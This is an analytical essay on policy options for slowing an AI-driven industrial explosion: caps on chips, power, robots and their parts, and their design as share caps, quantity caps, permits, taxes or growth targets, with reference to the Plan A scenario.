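Governments could make a chip cap bind sooner in two ways. They could limit how owners use existing chips, though finding and monitoring those chips would be much harder than counting new ones at a few factories. Or they could cap production well before AI can do most work. Barnett and colleagues based their moratorium on the hope that the computing needed for dangerous AI had not yet been built. When they wrote, in the middle of 2025, companies had sold about 12 million H100-equivalents by Epoch AI's count, and the stock has probably quadrupled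 since. A moratorium could still slow the training of more capable models, because companies would have to fit larger training runs onto the same chips. It would do less to stop them from running the models they already had.

### Would chips slow an industrial explosion anyway?

Some people expect chip production to hold back automated growth even if nobody caps it. A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* told Binder that doubling the output of cutting-edge chips every year could be the main obstacle to doubling everything else. The industry is extremely complex and its projects take years, so more money might not make it grow much faster. The reader thought the problem might start at the fourth doubling rather than the first, and didn't expect it to prevent a fairly fast industrial explosion.

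Binder, replying as djbinder, didn't see how chips could be the bottleneck in an economy that already had the right mix of industries for growth. Chip production needs only a small share of the economy's capital, even under pessimistic cost assumptions, and owners can make up for long lead times by building more capacity in advance.

A rough calculation supports this. Suppose all the capital behind computing had to be committed three years before it was useful, in an economy that doubled every year. The economy would need eight times as much computing when a plant opened as when construction began. Builders would have to plan for that, so about eight times as much capital would be tied up in computing as with no delay. Since computing is only 1.5–3% of capital, this would slow growth by between a tenth and a sixth.

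Binder was more cautious about an economy starting from today's factories. Part 2 of the series had made Binder sceptical of a chip bottleneck there too, but Binder acknowledged that the broad industry groups used in Part 2 could hide one. Binder also said that if AI needed 1,000 times more computing than a brain, chips could slow growth considerably, though probably not for long, because the cost of running AI keeps falling.

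Recent evidence partly supports each side. Packaging capacity has more than doubled each year on average, which is faster than Binder's whole economy would grow. But AI has grown partly by taking a larger share of what the chip industry already makes. TechInsights' *The Chip Insider* attributes most of the chip market's growth to higher prices. In constant dollars, the market is growing by only 11%, and growth in chip-making equipment is low.

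AI chips used only about 12% of advanced logic output in 2025, so manufacturers can still shift production to them from other chips. If AI's use doubled every year and total output stayed the same, AI would take all of it in about three years. After that, AI could grow only as fast as manufacturers built new plants or designers got more from each wafer. ASML, which makes the lithography machines those plants need, couldn't build eight times as many until its own suppliers expanded.

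Binder is probably right about an economy that has had time to adjust, and the reader may well be right about the first several years. But existing chips might be enough during those years. If the central estimate of computing per worker holds, neither slow chip production nor a cap on new chips would delay the early growth of automated industry very much, though both would if workers need far more computing.

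### How long would the chokepoints last?

The chokepoints exist because advanced chips are very hard to make and AI currently needs the best ones. Neither condition is permanent. If software progress cut the computing each worker needs to a tenth, a chip with a tenth of an H100's power could do the job an H100 does now. Many more companies can make these chips, and they don't need EUV machines. Another reader told Binder that EUV lithography might be hard to expand quickly, but that production of less advanced chips would be much easier to scale up.

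AI could also help others make advanced chips. EUV took ASML and its partners decades to develop, partly because few people had the necessary skills. An AI with those skills could work on every part of the machine at once, and automated workshops could build and test prototypes around the clock. No one knows how much time this would save, since engineers would still have to learn from physical tests. But a cap would make chips scarce and expensive, so companies and governments would have a strong incentive to find a way around it.

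Koopmanschap and Barten think the plants needed to make frontier AI chips are too large and complex to hide today, and they expect that to remain true for the next few years. They expect it to change as dangerous AI comes to need less computing. A country might then be able to hide a small plant making simpler chips, though they think the data centres using those chips would be even harder to find than the plant. Their analysis leaves out gaming chips and ordinary processors, which could become useful for automated work as software improves. Regulating those as well would mean controlling a much larger industry, with many more suppliers and billions of customers.

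Governments could make the chokepoints last longer by controlling chip-making equipment as well as chips. ASML's machines need spare parts and regular servicing, so even a plant that already has them depends on the company to keep running. This dependence would slow a country trying to expand in secret with Western equipment, but it wouldn't affect machines the country had learned to build itself.

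## Could energy and robot production be limited too?

Governments could limit electricity fairly easily, because every large user already needs a metered connection and usually several permits. Unlike a cap on new chips, a limit on electricity would also restrict the use of chips that companies already own. But most electricity goes to homes and ordinary industry, so a general limit would hurt nearly everyone. Robots are harder to limit, because many kinds of machine can do a robot's work and nearly all the parts come from industries that also supply cars and factory equipment.

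### What a new power supply requires

A data centre or factory that runs on grid power needs generating capacity, transmission lines, transformers to change the voltage, and a connection agreement with the grid operator. The source of the electricity varies by region. *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* (Kitson, 2026) summarises forecasts from the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body. The IEA expects that by 2030 natural gas will supply around 60% of the electricity for data centres in the United States, coal will supply nearly half of the electricity for AI data centres in China, and renewables will supply around 70% in the European Union.

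Three companies make most of the world's large gas turbines: GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries. Turbine orders rose 70% in 2025, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. *The IEA Weighs in*, a newsletter article on the same research, reports waits of about five years for gas turbines and two to three years for transformers. Manufacturers are wary of building too much capacity, so they are mostly expanding existing factories instead of opening new ones.

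Grid connections are also slow. The IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030* reports that more than 2,500 gigawatts of projects are stuck in connection queues worldwide, including power plants, batteries and large users such as data centres. Up to 1,600 gigawatts could connect in the near term if grid operators used existing lines better and offered more flexible terms. Much of the delay therefore comes from rules and procedures, which governments could change to speed up or slow down connections.

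Turbines are less of a chokepoint than they look, because a limit on them would mainly affect the United States. China relies much more on coal and makes over four-fifths of the world's solar panels, so it could keep adding power without Western turbines.

### How much power data centres will use

The IEA's November 2026 outlook projects that data centres will use about 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030, twice as much as now. That is an average of about 114 gigawatts. The projection comes from the agency's Stated Policies Scenario, so it would change if governments changed their policies (Euronews, *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns*, 2026). Large AI sites, 93 in all, account for around 50 gigawatts of projected capacity, according to *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, 2026).

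Supply shortages already act as a limit. The largest technology companies invested more than $400 billion in 2025, and the IEA expected that to rise by another 75% in 2026. Yet the IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) explains that its central forecast for 2030 has barely changed since 2025, because shortages of energy equipment and chips are holding back construction. Extra spending has run into the same shortages, which suggests that a limit on physical equipment would be harder to get around with money than a limit on spending.

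But a power limit would not hold computing steady. Electricity use by AI-focused data centres grew 50% in 2025, while Li's estimate, mentioned in the previous section, is that total AI computing capacity grows 2.6-fold in a year. The two figures cover different periods, and some chips are sold before they are switched on, but together they suggest that each unit of electricity now supports perhaps 70% more computing than a year earlier. If that pace continued, a regulator would have to cut the permitted power by about 40% a year to keep computing constant.

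Software makes the problem worse. The IEA finds that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, though newer uses such as AI agents can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy than a simple text answer. A power limit would therefore work better alongside a chip limit than in place of one. If a company has declared only half its chips, its electricity use may reveal the rest.

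### Why electricity is a blunt control

The IEA tracks AI data centres by satellite and found that their capacity had more than tripled in 18 months. A regulator could limit the power a site draws with existing technology, since grid operators already set a maximum in the connection agreement and the site's meter shows whether it exceeds that maximum.

Companies can avoid the grid by generating their own power. They have proposed about 70 gigawatts of on-site capacity for data centres, of which 5.6 gigawatts is under construction, nearly all in the United States. The IEA thinks on-site gas plants might supply 15 to 27 gigawatts by 2030. These plants are expensive because a data centre with no grid connection needs spare generators, so its owner must build 30% to 70% more capacity than the site uses. The plants also need turbines, which are scarce.

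On-site power plants still leave evidence. In Memphis, Elon Musk's company xAI started running gas turbines at its data centre before it had air-quality permits for them. Aerial photographs taken for an environmental group in 2025 showed 35 turbines on the site, and the county later issued a permit for 15. The case is mixed evidence for a regulator, because outsiders could count the turbines from the air, but the data centre was already running by then.

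A broader limit on electricity could also slow automated factories. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026) forecasts that world demand will grow by 3.6% in 2026, a pace that would double it in about 20 years. An automated economy that doubled every year would soon need its power supply to double almost as fast. Capping growth in electricity generation at 7% a year would allow nearly twice the forecast growth rate, but would eventually stop the economy from doubling every year.

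A cap on the world's total electricity would still leave automated industry a lot of room to grow. If it started with 1% of the supply, it could double more than six times by outbidding everyone else. Households and ordinary firms would face soaring prices long before the cap stopped that growth. Governments could prevent this by reserving power for households or limiting automated plants separately, but then they would again have to decide which plants were automated. Factories could also avoid the cap by burning gas or coal directly, since electricity supplies only about a fifth of the energy that final users consume.

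Limiting only data centres would be more precise, because they will still use only about 3% of the world's electricity in 2030. It would restrict the computing that runs the robots, but not the factories themselves, and it would also harm banks, hospitals and video services that use the same data centres.

### Restrictions on building data centres

Some governments already restrict data centres, mostly to protect electricity supplies and local residents. For several years, Ireland's grid operator accepted almost no new ones around Dublin, because data centres were using more than a fifth of the country's metered electricity. In December 2025, Ireland's energy regulator replaced this informal freeze with a rule that new data centres must provide generation or storage, on site or nearby, to match their demand. The rule allows growth but makes it slower and more expensive.

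A 2025 Texas law requires new users of 75 megawatts or more to be able to cut their consumption when the grid is close to failing. The law does not limit how many data centres companies build, but it gives the grid operator a practical way to reduce large sites' power use, which any power cap would also need.

American towns and counties have gone further. St. Charles, Missouri, banned new data centres for a year in August 2025 after residents opposed a large project. Data Center Watch, a research project that tracks local opposition, counted $18 billion worth of American projects that were blocked and $46 billion worth that were delayed between May 2024 and March 2025. In early 2026, legislators in several states, including New York, introduced bills to pause construction statewide.

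These restrictions have changed where companies build more clearly than how much they build. The sums Data Center Watch counted are large but small next to what technology companies invest each year, and a delayed project may still go ahead. When Singapore stopped approving new data centres from 2019 to 2022, many developers built across the border in the Malaysian state of Johor instead. Local limits could slow the whole industry if enough places adopted them at once. However, the IEA lists community opposition as only one of several pressures on construction, alongside shortages of equipment and grid connections.

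### What goes into a robot

A humanoid robot contains motors, gears, screws, magnets, sensors, batteries and chips. Motors spin fast but with little force, so most joints need a reducer, a set of precision gears that reduces speed and increases force. A typical humanoid has 20 to 40 reducers. In some joints, a screw turns the motor's rotation into a straight push.

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report for Epoch AI, estimates how many humanoid robots the world could build each year if every available part went into them. The table combines its estimates for gears, screws, motors and sensors with rough calculations for magnets and batteries that assume 4 kilograms of magnets and a 2-kilowatt-hour battery per robot.

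| Part | Main suppliers | Humanoids a year from current supply |
|---|---|---|
| Planetary and cycloidal reducers | Japanese firms such as Nabtesco, with Chinese firms expanding | 500,000 |
| Strain wave reducers, for compact joints | Harmonic Drive Systems (Japan), Leaderdrive (China) | 1 million |
| Torque sensors and precise position sensors | Many specialist firms | 1.25 million |
| Planetary roller screws | A few European specialists, with Chinese firms expanding | 1.5 million |
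| Servo motors | Many firms in Japan, Europe and China | 4.5 million |
| Rare-earth magnets | China (about nine-tenths) | about 60 million |
| Batteries | China (about four-fifths) | about 1 billion |
| Onboard chips | Nvidia and others, using outside manufacturers such as TSMC | no estimate |

Reducers are the scarcest part, but they would make a weak chokepoint. Their makers work to tolerances of micrometres, compared with nanometres for chips, and don't need clean rooms. Denain and Rivière expect output to double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030 even without a surge in demand. If demand does surge, they think output could grow 10- to 30-fold. Robots with very dexterous hands would use up the supply faster. Tesla's current design has about 50 actuators (powered joints) in each hand, which could triple the number of reducers per robot. However, many warehouse and factory jobs don't need such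 hands.

Magnets are plentiful, but China controls most of the supply. In April 2025, during a trade dispute with the United States, it began requiring export licences for seven rare-earth elements and for magnets containing them. Some of these elements keep magnets strong at high temperatures. By May, China's magnet exports had fallen by about three-quarters from a year earlier, and carmakers in several countries had halted some production. Musk said the restrictions had affected Tesla's humanoid robot because China wanted assurances that the magnets would not go into weapons. China announced wider controls in October 2025 but suspended them for a year the following month, leaving the April licensing requirement in place.

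The episode showed that China could restrict robot production elsewhere within weeks. Other countries couldn't do the same to China, so magnets would be a poor basis for a limit that applied equally to both sides. The restrictions also pushed buyers to find other sources. In July 2025, the US Defense Department agreed to buy a stake in the rare-earth miner MP Materials and guaranteed it a minimum price. Engineers can build motors without rare earths, though these motors are usually heavier for the same power.

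### How many robots the world makes

Denain and Rivière estimate that manufacturers produced about 16,000 humanoids in 2025, along with 81,000 four-legged robots, 570,000 robotic arms, 16 million drones and 33 million wheeled robots, most of them vacuum cleaners. Output was doubling every six months for humanoids and every ten months for four-legged robots, but was on course to take about eight years to double for robotic arms. The humanoid rate is a poor guide to future growth because output is growing from a tiny base and most buyers want the robots for research or publicity.

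Forecasts for humanoid robots in 2026 differ by a factor of three. Bank of America expects manufacturers to ship 90,000 in 2026 and 1.2 million in 2030, Fortune (2026) reports. UBS put 2026 demand at 30,000, according to *UBS Identifies When Humanoid Robots Will Invade Factory Floors* (2026), and expected only a small proportion to do even simple tasks on their own outside entertainment and robot training. If the six-month doubling continued, the 2026 figure would be about 64,000, between the two forecasts.

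Denain and Rivière also ask what would happen if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work at the end of 2027. They think manufacturers could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 and could plausibly reach 5 to 10 million, but that more than 15 million would take unusually good luck. Reaching 5 to 15 million from the output forecast for 2026 would mean doubling production every six to nine months for more than four years. Production has recently grown at least that fast, but the pace gets much harder to sustain once each doubling adds millions of robots instead of thousands.

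In comparable past cases, sudden demand multiplied the yearly growth factor of production by 1.4 to 2.2. When the United States entered the Second World War, for example, yearly growth in its fighter-plane output went from 1.25-fold to 2.8-fold. On that basis alone, humanoid production could reach 10 to 30 million a year by the end of 2030. Denain and Rivière settle on lower figures because new factories and reducers would take time to build. They also leave out robots building robots and assume that people run the expansion, so their figures are of little use for estimating how fast production could grow once automated factories are common.

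Factory space is unlikely to limit robot production. Making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet, roughly 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. The world's car plants make about 90 million vehicles a year, or about one for every 10 square feet, so converting an eighth of them would provide enough space. Ford needed 8 to 10 months to convert a plant in Kentucky to electric vehicles. New factories can open within 6 to 9 months in China, but usually take more than two years in Western countries. A regulator who wanted to stop a surge might therefore have less than a year's warning, and in the early months a conversion could look like an ordinary model change at a car plant.

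### What counts as a robot?

A cap on humanoids would be easy to evade because most work doesn't require legs or a head. A manufacturer could put two arms on a wheeled base and sell it as a warehouse machine. *The Industrial Explosion* predicts that many early machines will be humanoid because most equipment suits human bodies, and that more efficient designs will follow.

A broader definition would have to include automated excavators, robot arms and driverless lorries, all of which replace human labour. But an automated excavator is mostly an ordinary excavator with cameras, a computer and new software. Its owner might add these years after buying it, so a limit on robot sales wouldn't cover it, while a limit on all excavators would also restrict the ones people drive.

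A count of machines also ignores how much work each one does, as in the earlier example of the biscuit-packing arm. A regulator could instead count the hours of human labour each machine replaces, but that number can change with the machine's software. If an update made a robot twice as fast, its owner could exceed the limit without buying anything.

Limiting parts has a similar problem. The World Economic Forum's *Humanoid robots offer both disruption and promise. Here’s why* (2025) describes a supply chain that draws on several industries, including chips, AI systems, actuators and sensors. Cars use the same magnets and batteries, and machine tools use many of the same motors, screws and bearings. Reducers are more specific to robots, but building 500,000 humanoids would take all the cycloidal reducers the world currently makes, leaving none for the robot arms that weld cars. A cap on reducers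 also wouldn't limit lorries and excavators, which don't need them.

### Which control point is best?

The table compares the main options as they stand today. The ratings are judgements, and several would change if software improved or new suppliers appeared.

| What to limit | Number of suppliers | Visibility | Ease of substitution | Harm to ordinary users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | One to three at key stages | High at the factory, lower after sale | Hard now, easier as software improves | Small if limited to AI memory or packaging |
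| Power for data centres | Many, but usually one grid operator per site | High | Moderate: on-site power, more efficient chips | Moderate: shared online services |
| All electricity | Thousands | High | Moderate: direct use of fuel, greater efficiency | Very large |
| Precision reducers | A few large firms, with more entering | Low | Fairly easy: other designs and machines | Moderate: car and machine-tool makers |
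| Rare-earth magnets | Many firms, mostly in China | Low after sale | Moderate: heavier motors | Large: cars, wind turbines, electronics |
| Complete robots | More than 50 humanoid makers, plus makers of vehicles and machinery | Moderate at the factory, low after sale | Very easy | Large if the definition is broad |

Chips have the fewest suppliers and are the hardest to replace, while electricity is easier to observe. A chip cap would restrict the more efficient hardware that would otherwise weaken a power limit, and a limit on data-centre power would cover chips sold before the cap began. Together, the two limits could restrain robots of every shape, as long as the robots relied on data centres. If software improved enough for a small onboard chip to run a robot, neither limit would restrain that robot.

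A direct cap on robots would be most useful in that case, but also hardest to enforce, because the chip could go into almost any machine. Governments might do better to require permits for all very large machinery plants, whatever they make. A few dozen plants are easier to inspect than millions of robots, though carmakers and other ordinary manufacturers would need permits too.

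## What forms could a cap take?

Once a government has decided whether to limit chips, power or robots, it needs a rule for how much to allow and who may build. It could cap the share of output that owners reinvest or the number of machines they own, issue permits that owners can trade, tax new machines, license each project, or set a growth target and leave an official body to meet it. These designs can all produce the same growth rate if the regulator's forecasts are right, but their results differ if the forecasts are wrong.

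| Design | What the rule fixes | What can still vary | How firms would probably respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share cap | Percentage of output reinvested | Number of machines, growth rate | Relabel spending, get more output from each machine |
| Quantity cap | Number or capacity of machines | Profit per machine, total spending | Build more powerful machines or kinds the cap doesn't count |
| Tradable permits | Total number or capacity of machines | Who owns them, the permit price | Bid for permits, hoard them if they expect prices to rise |
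| Tax on automated investment | Extra cost of each machine | Number of machines | Build whatever is still profitable |
| Building licences | Which projects may start | Size and productivity of each project | Propose bigger projects, lobby officials |
| Growth target | The intended path of growth | The limits needed to stay on it | Build early, before the limits tighten |

### Share caps and quantity caps

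Suppose two automated firms each have 100 units of equipment, and one produces 80 units of net output a year while the other produces 40. A share cap of 10% of net output lets them add 8 and 4 units of equipment, or 12 in total. If both firms double their productivity, the same cap lets them add 24. A quantity cap of 12 units would not rise, so the extra output would have to go to something else, such as consumption.

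A quantity cap can also end exponential growth. If owners may add 10 machines a year to a stock of 100, the stock grows by 10% in the first year but by 5% in the year after it reaches 200. If the permitted number rises by a fixed percentage each year, growth stays exponential.

The weakness of a quantity cap is that producers can put more into each unit it counts. In 1981 Japan agreed to limit its car exports to the United States to 1.68 million a year, and its carmakers responded with larger and better-equipped models. Robot makers would have the same incentive to put more arms, speed and strength into each permitted machine. Counting chips by computing power instead of by number avoids much of this problem, but there is no equally good measure for robots.

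Proposals for AI include both quantity caps and share caps, though mostly for research. Scher and colleagues propose a quantity cap on the scale of AI training. Rodriguez and Cox list a share cap among the ideas of Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads AI Futures Project. Under this cap, companies might have to use 80% of their compute to serve customers and only 20% for research and development. Neither rule would limit how many robot factories could be built.

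### Tradable permits

With tradable permits, the government sets the total and owners buy and sell shares of it. If one firm can earn $250,000 a year from a robot and another can earn $100,000, both gain when the second firm sells its permit to the first. The number of robots stays the same and their output is worth more. Trading therefore lowers the cost of the cap, but the permits go to the highest bidder, whether that is a hospital or a missile maker.

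A permit could cover either building a machine or running one. Once an owner has used a permit to build, the government has little control over the machine for the rest of its life. A permit to run a machine can expire every year, so the government can tighten the limit later and apply it to machines that existed before the cap. Owners would reasonably dislike this, because a tighter limit could leave them with expensive robots they aren't allowed to run.

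The government also has to decide who gets the initial permits. If a permit is worth $200,000, giving a million of them to existing owners is a gift of $200 billion. An auction would raise about the same sum for the public.

Bornstein and Bedi propose a permit market for computing in *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026), but their aim is to make AI more efficient, reduce its environmental impact and help universities and small companies compete. They estimate that a company answering 2.5 billion prompts a day performs around 10²⁷ operations a year, about as many as it takes to train a leading model. A permit system that covered only training would therefore miss a lot of computing. In their system, a company that needs fewer operations can profit by selling its spare allowance. This incentive makes sense for saving energy, but it would partly undermine a cap meant to slow takeoff, because a company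 that halved the operations needed for each task could do twice as much work with the same permits.

### A tax on automated investment

A tax fixes the extra cost of a machine and lets owners decide how many to build. Suppose an economy has 100 units of equipment and a maximum growth rate of 0.8 a year, and its owners spend 40 of their 80 units of annual net output on new machines. If the government taxes machines at 100% of their price and owners still spend 40 units, 20 go to machines and 20 to the government. Growth falls from 0.4 to 0.2 a year, and output takes three and a half years to double instead of 21 months.

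A tax works as a cap only if the government doesn't invest the revenue in machines. If it pays the money to citizens who spend it on food and homes, the tax turns investment into consumption. If the government builds its own robot factories with the money, the economy grows as fast as before.

Owners might also spend more to make up for the tax. A machine that returned 80% a year before a 100% tax still returns 40% after it, which is far better than most investments today. Reducing the return to 10% would take a 700% tax. Similarly, Binder's $30,000 robot pays for itself in six weeks by replacing labour worth $30 an hour. A 100% tax would extend the payback time to 12 weeks, and extending it to a year would take a tax of about $230,000.

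That figure would soon be wrong, because the price of robot labour would fall as robots became common. At $5 an hour, the same robot with the same tax would take six years to pay for itself. So a fixed tax that barely slowed growth at first could nearly stop it later.

Current proposals for automation taxes are mostly about jobs. Santens (2026), in *A 4-Day Workweek, Medicare for All, and the Tax*, describes a paper in which Falk and Tsoukalas argue that companies can't stop racing to automate on their own, even when they know it will hurt them. Falk and Tsoukalas recommend a Pigovian tax, which makes each company pay for the harm its decisions do to others. Santens would let companies avoid the tax by sharing their gains, for example through a four-day week at full pay or lower prices. OpenAI has also called for robot taxes and a public wealth fund (Quartz, *OpenAI calls for robot taxes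 and a public wealth fund*). A tax designed around layoffs could miss the investment that matters most for an industrial explosion, because a company can build a new robot factory without laying anyone off.

### Why compounding growth favours quantities

If a regulator knew exactly what machines were worth to their owners, a tax and a cap could give the same result. In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), the economist Martin Weitzman asked which is better when the regulator doesn't know.

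Suppose a regulator wants owners to build a million robots a year. It expects the millionth robot to be worth $200,000 to its owner after the cost of making it, and expects that value to fall by $100,000 with each further million built. It could charge a tax of $200,000 per robot or issue a million permits. If every robot turns out to be worth $100,000 more than expected, owners build 2 million under the tax. Under permits, they still build a million, and the permit price rises to $300,000.

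Which mistake is worse depends on how the harm grows. Suppose the millionth robot does $200,000 of harm to other people, and each further million raises the harm per robot by a fixed amount. The table shows how much each rule would cost society compared with building the ideal number of robots.

| Rule | Harm per robot rises by $25,000 per million | Harm per robot rises by $400,000 per million |
|---|---|---|
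| $200,000 tax | $2.5 billion | $160 billion |
| A million permits | $40 billion | $10 billion |

The tax is better if the harm from an extra robot rises more slowly than its value to owners falls as the number of robots grows, and the cap is better if the harm rises faster. In this example, they are equally good when the harm from an extra robot rises by $100,000 for every million robots added.

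A cap would probably work better than a tax for automated production. An economy that can make its own workers doesn't run short of them, so the value of another machine falls slowly as more are built. A small error in the tax could then cause a very large error in the number of machines.

The danger also seems likely to rise steeply with speed. If a legislature needs two years to respond to a new problem, an economy growing at 0.2 a year reaches 1.5 times its original size in that time. At 0.8 it reaches 5 times, and at 1.6 almost 25 times. Errors in the growth rate compound too. If a regulator sets a tax to hold growth to 0.2 and growth turns out to be 0.4, after five years the economy is 2.7 times its planned size.

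The economist Robert Stavins pointed out in 1996 that if the same surprise makes an activity both more profitable and more harmful, a tax allows more of it just when there should be less. A breakthrough that let robots build factories twice as fast would probably be such a surprise, so this also favours a cap over a tax here.

Many economists prefer taxing carbon dioxide to capping it, because the harm depends on the total built up over decades, and one year's excess adds little to that total. The argument is weaker for automated production, even if the danger depends only on the total number of machines, because machines can build more machines and one year's excess would keep growing.

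Weitzman's argument assumes that the regulator can correctly measure the quantity being capped. A cap on the number of robots could fail as badly as a tax if each robot's abilities doubled every year. The argument also favours caps only if fast growth is dangerous and the harm rises steeply with it. If fast growth turned out mostly harmless, a strict cap would do more harm than a tax.

### Plan A's caps on robots and computing

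AI Futures Project published its scenario *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, and later bring in other countries. They make AI research public and put AI chips in data centres that both sides can inspect. In the early 2030s AI and robots still make the economy grow extremely fast, so the countries limit industry as well.

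Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) gives one reason for this. If the American economy grew by 150% a year and China's by 100%, the size of the American economy relative to China's would increase about ninefold in ten years. A country that expected to fall that far behind might abandon the agreement.

Under these limits, countries allow AI-enabled industry only in special economic zones, which all sides monitor much as they monitor data centres. Countries also cap the production of robots and compute. Rodriguez and Cox describe the result as limiting growth to one doubling a year through a permit market for compute. The scenario's own text, which *Plan A by AI 2040* quotes, sets a looser and broader cap, limiting total robot and compute production to "'only' 4x annual growth", or two doublings a year.

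The figure of one doubling describes the economic outcome better than it describes the legal limit. The review reports that American output grows a little over 80% a year from 2033 to 2039, doubling about every 14 months. Rodriguez and Cox give a similar figure of about 85% for 2032–33. A footnote to the scenario, which a reader quoted under the AI Futures Project announcement, gives an estimate of roughly 200-fold growth in world GDP during the 2030s. That is between seven and eight doublings in a decade, so the scenario's growth is slow only compared with even faster growth.

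### Would those limits bind?

A limit of one doubling a year allows a continuous growth rate of 0.69. If the maximum growth rate is 0.8, owners could reinvest 87% of their output and stay within the limit, so it would affect only those who wanted to reinvest more than that. At Binder's estimate of 0.59, which includes construction delays, the economy couldn't reach the limit. The limit would matter more as technology improved. At a maximum of 1.6, it would hold reinvestment to 43%.

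A fourfold increase every year is a growth rate of 1.39. An economy with a maximum growth rate of 0.8 couldn't reach that, and one with a maximum of 1.6 could reinvest 87% of its output without exceeding it. But robots and chips are only part of the economy, and for a while owners could multiply them much faster than everything else.

A limit of one doubling a year would immediately slow growth in computing, since the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter already grows about 2.5-fold a year. A limit of fourfold growth a year would not slow it at today's pace. If production grew as fast as each limit allowed, yearly production after five years would be 32 times today's under the tighter limit and about 1,000 times today's under the looser one. Production of humanoid robots was recently doubling every six months, which is fourfold growth a year, though from a tiny base.

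The scenario caps the United States at 80 million robots and 5 billion H100-equivalents in 2032. If these are totals in use, the robot cap would limit factories far more than the compute cap would. If a robot does the work of about four full-time employees, as Binder assumes, 80 million robots could do the physical work of 320 million people, about twice the American workforce. On the central estimate of computing per worker, 5 billion H100-equivalents could replace more than 40 billion workers. The compute cap would therefore mainly limit research and office work, unless physical work needs far more computing than estimated.

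It is less clear whether anyone could build enough robots to reach the cap. Denain and Rivière thought manufacturers could be making between 1.5 and 10 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. If the world made 3 million in 2030 and quadrupled production every year, it would have made about 63 million by the end of 2032, fewer than the American cap alone. Starting from 10 million, it would have made about 210 million. The scenario assumes demand exceeds the cap, so its robot permits cost around $200,000 each.

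### Who gets the permits and the money?

According to Buteau's review, *AI 2040 Is a Governance Plan, Not a Forecast*, each country in the scenario has a national cap, and governments auction permits to firms and pay citizens a dividend from the proceeds. Buteau puts the American dividend at $45,000 a person in 2032.

These figures are consistent if firms pay for their permits every year. Permits for eighty million robots at $200,000 each would raise $16 trillion a year, or about $47,000 per American, before any revenue from compute permits. A robot that replaced $30-an-hour labour around the clock would earn about $260,000 a year, so an annual permit would cost most of that. But if a permit lasted for the robot's life, $200,000 would be surprisingly cheap, since the owner would earn it back in nine months. The review's author also expected a higher price.

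In Astral Codex Ten's different account, the dividend begins at $25,000 in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million in 2035, with both amounts adjusted for falling prices. The dividend is tied to compute, but fourfold annual growth in compute would produce only a 16-fold rise over those two years. The dividend rises 64-fold, so much of the increase must come from falling prices. The $1.6 million is therefore a poor guide to how much governments would collect.

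The dividend has an economic effect as well as a political one. Firms can't buy machines with the money they pay for permits, and the citizens who receive it will probably spend much of it on consumption. They might also buy shares in robot companies, but the cap would still limit how many robots those companies could run.

The hardest design question is how to divide the total between countries. *Plan A by AI 2040* says there is no natural formula. Basing caps on existing machines would favor China, which has about five times as many industrial robots as the United States. Equal permits per person would reduce that lead to about four to one, the ratio of their populations. Mowshowitz's *Introduction For and Reactions To Plan A* notes that the Plan A scenario changes countries' shares of robots. Countries would also have to agree on what counts as a robot.

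The review suggests leaving robots out of the original agreement and adding them a year or two later, so that these disputes don't delay limits on AI itself. It also calls 2032 rather late for a cap meant to soften the shock to workers, which it predicts for around 2031 if governments do nothing. A country could resolve the conflict between these two concerns by starting with a domestic cap.

Software and ordinary electronics could force the scenario's rules to expand from a few chip buyers to everyone who makes laptops. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* reports an estimate that training one frontier model would take 5–10% of all the world's phones and computers. If production of consumer devices were on track to roughly double from today's level, governments might bring those devices under a permit system or require chips that can't train AI.

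### A growth target and a central bank for AI

With a growth target, the government would set the growth rate to aim for and leave an official body to choose the limits, much as it gives a central bank an inflation target. The body could change the number of permits every quarter without new legislation. It couldn't rely on interest rates, the usual tool of central banks, because an owner whose machines return 80% a year would still borrow at 40%, a rate at which hardly anyone could afford a mortgage.

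One proposal would create a "global central bank for AI" to hold automation to between 0.4 and 0.6 percentage points of the world economy a year. It assumes people can cope with AI's current yearly improvement, but not with yearly improvements that keep doubling. At 0.6 points a year, AI would take 80 years to go from 2% of the economy to 50%. The proposal favours economic measures over tests of AI ability because the tests are easier to game and harder for the public to understand.

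This limit would be strict from the start. If AI did 2% of the world's work and that share doubled in a year, the increase would be more than three times the limit. Automation could grow by at most 30% in the first year, and by at most 3% a year once its share reached 20%.

A limit on AI's share of the economy wouldn't necessarily limit physical production. If the price of automated goods halves whenever their output doubles, their share of the economy stays the same no matter how many factories owners build. Computing has already followed roughly this pattern. The limit also wouldn't restrain growth once AI did all the work. A fixed yearly limit on new robots and chips would more reliably keep growth linear.

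A body with a growth target would also have to decide what to do when the target is missed. Suppose it wants the number of machines to grow by 20% a year, from 100 to 120 and then to 144, but there are already 130 by the end of the first year. If it allows another 20%, owners add 26 and the total stays above the original path. If it tries to return to that path, it allows only 14. Owners who expected it to allow the full 20% would have a reason to build early.

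### What wartime controls achieved

Governments have rationed investment before, though usually to speed up some production rather than to slow all of it. In 1942 the American armed forces ordered more ships, aircraft and tanks than the country had metal to make. Officials ranked orders by priority, but gave so many orders top ratings that a high rating no longer guaranteed delivery. In 1943 the War Production Board, the agency in charge of war industry, replaced this system with the Controlled Materials Plan, which covered steel, copper and aluminium.

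Every quarter, the army, the navy and other agencies estimated how much of each metal they needed. The board compared the requests with the expected supply and gave each agency an allotment. The navy might then allot 10,000 tons of steel to a shipyard, which might pass 1,000 tons to a boiler maker. Mills filled orders that carried an allotment number, so the board could direct thousands of factories by controlling a few suppliers. A chip cap could use the same method, with allotments passing from countries to cloud companies and then to their customers.

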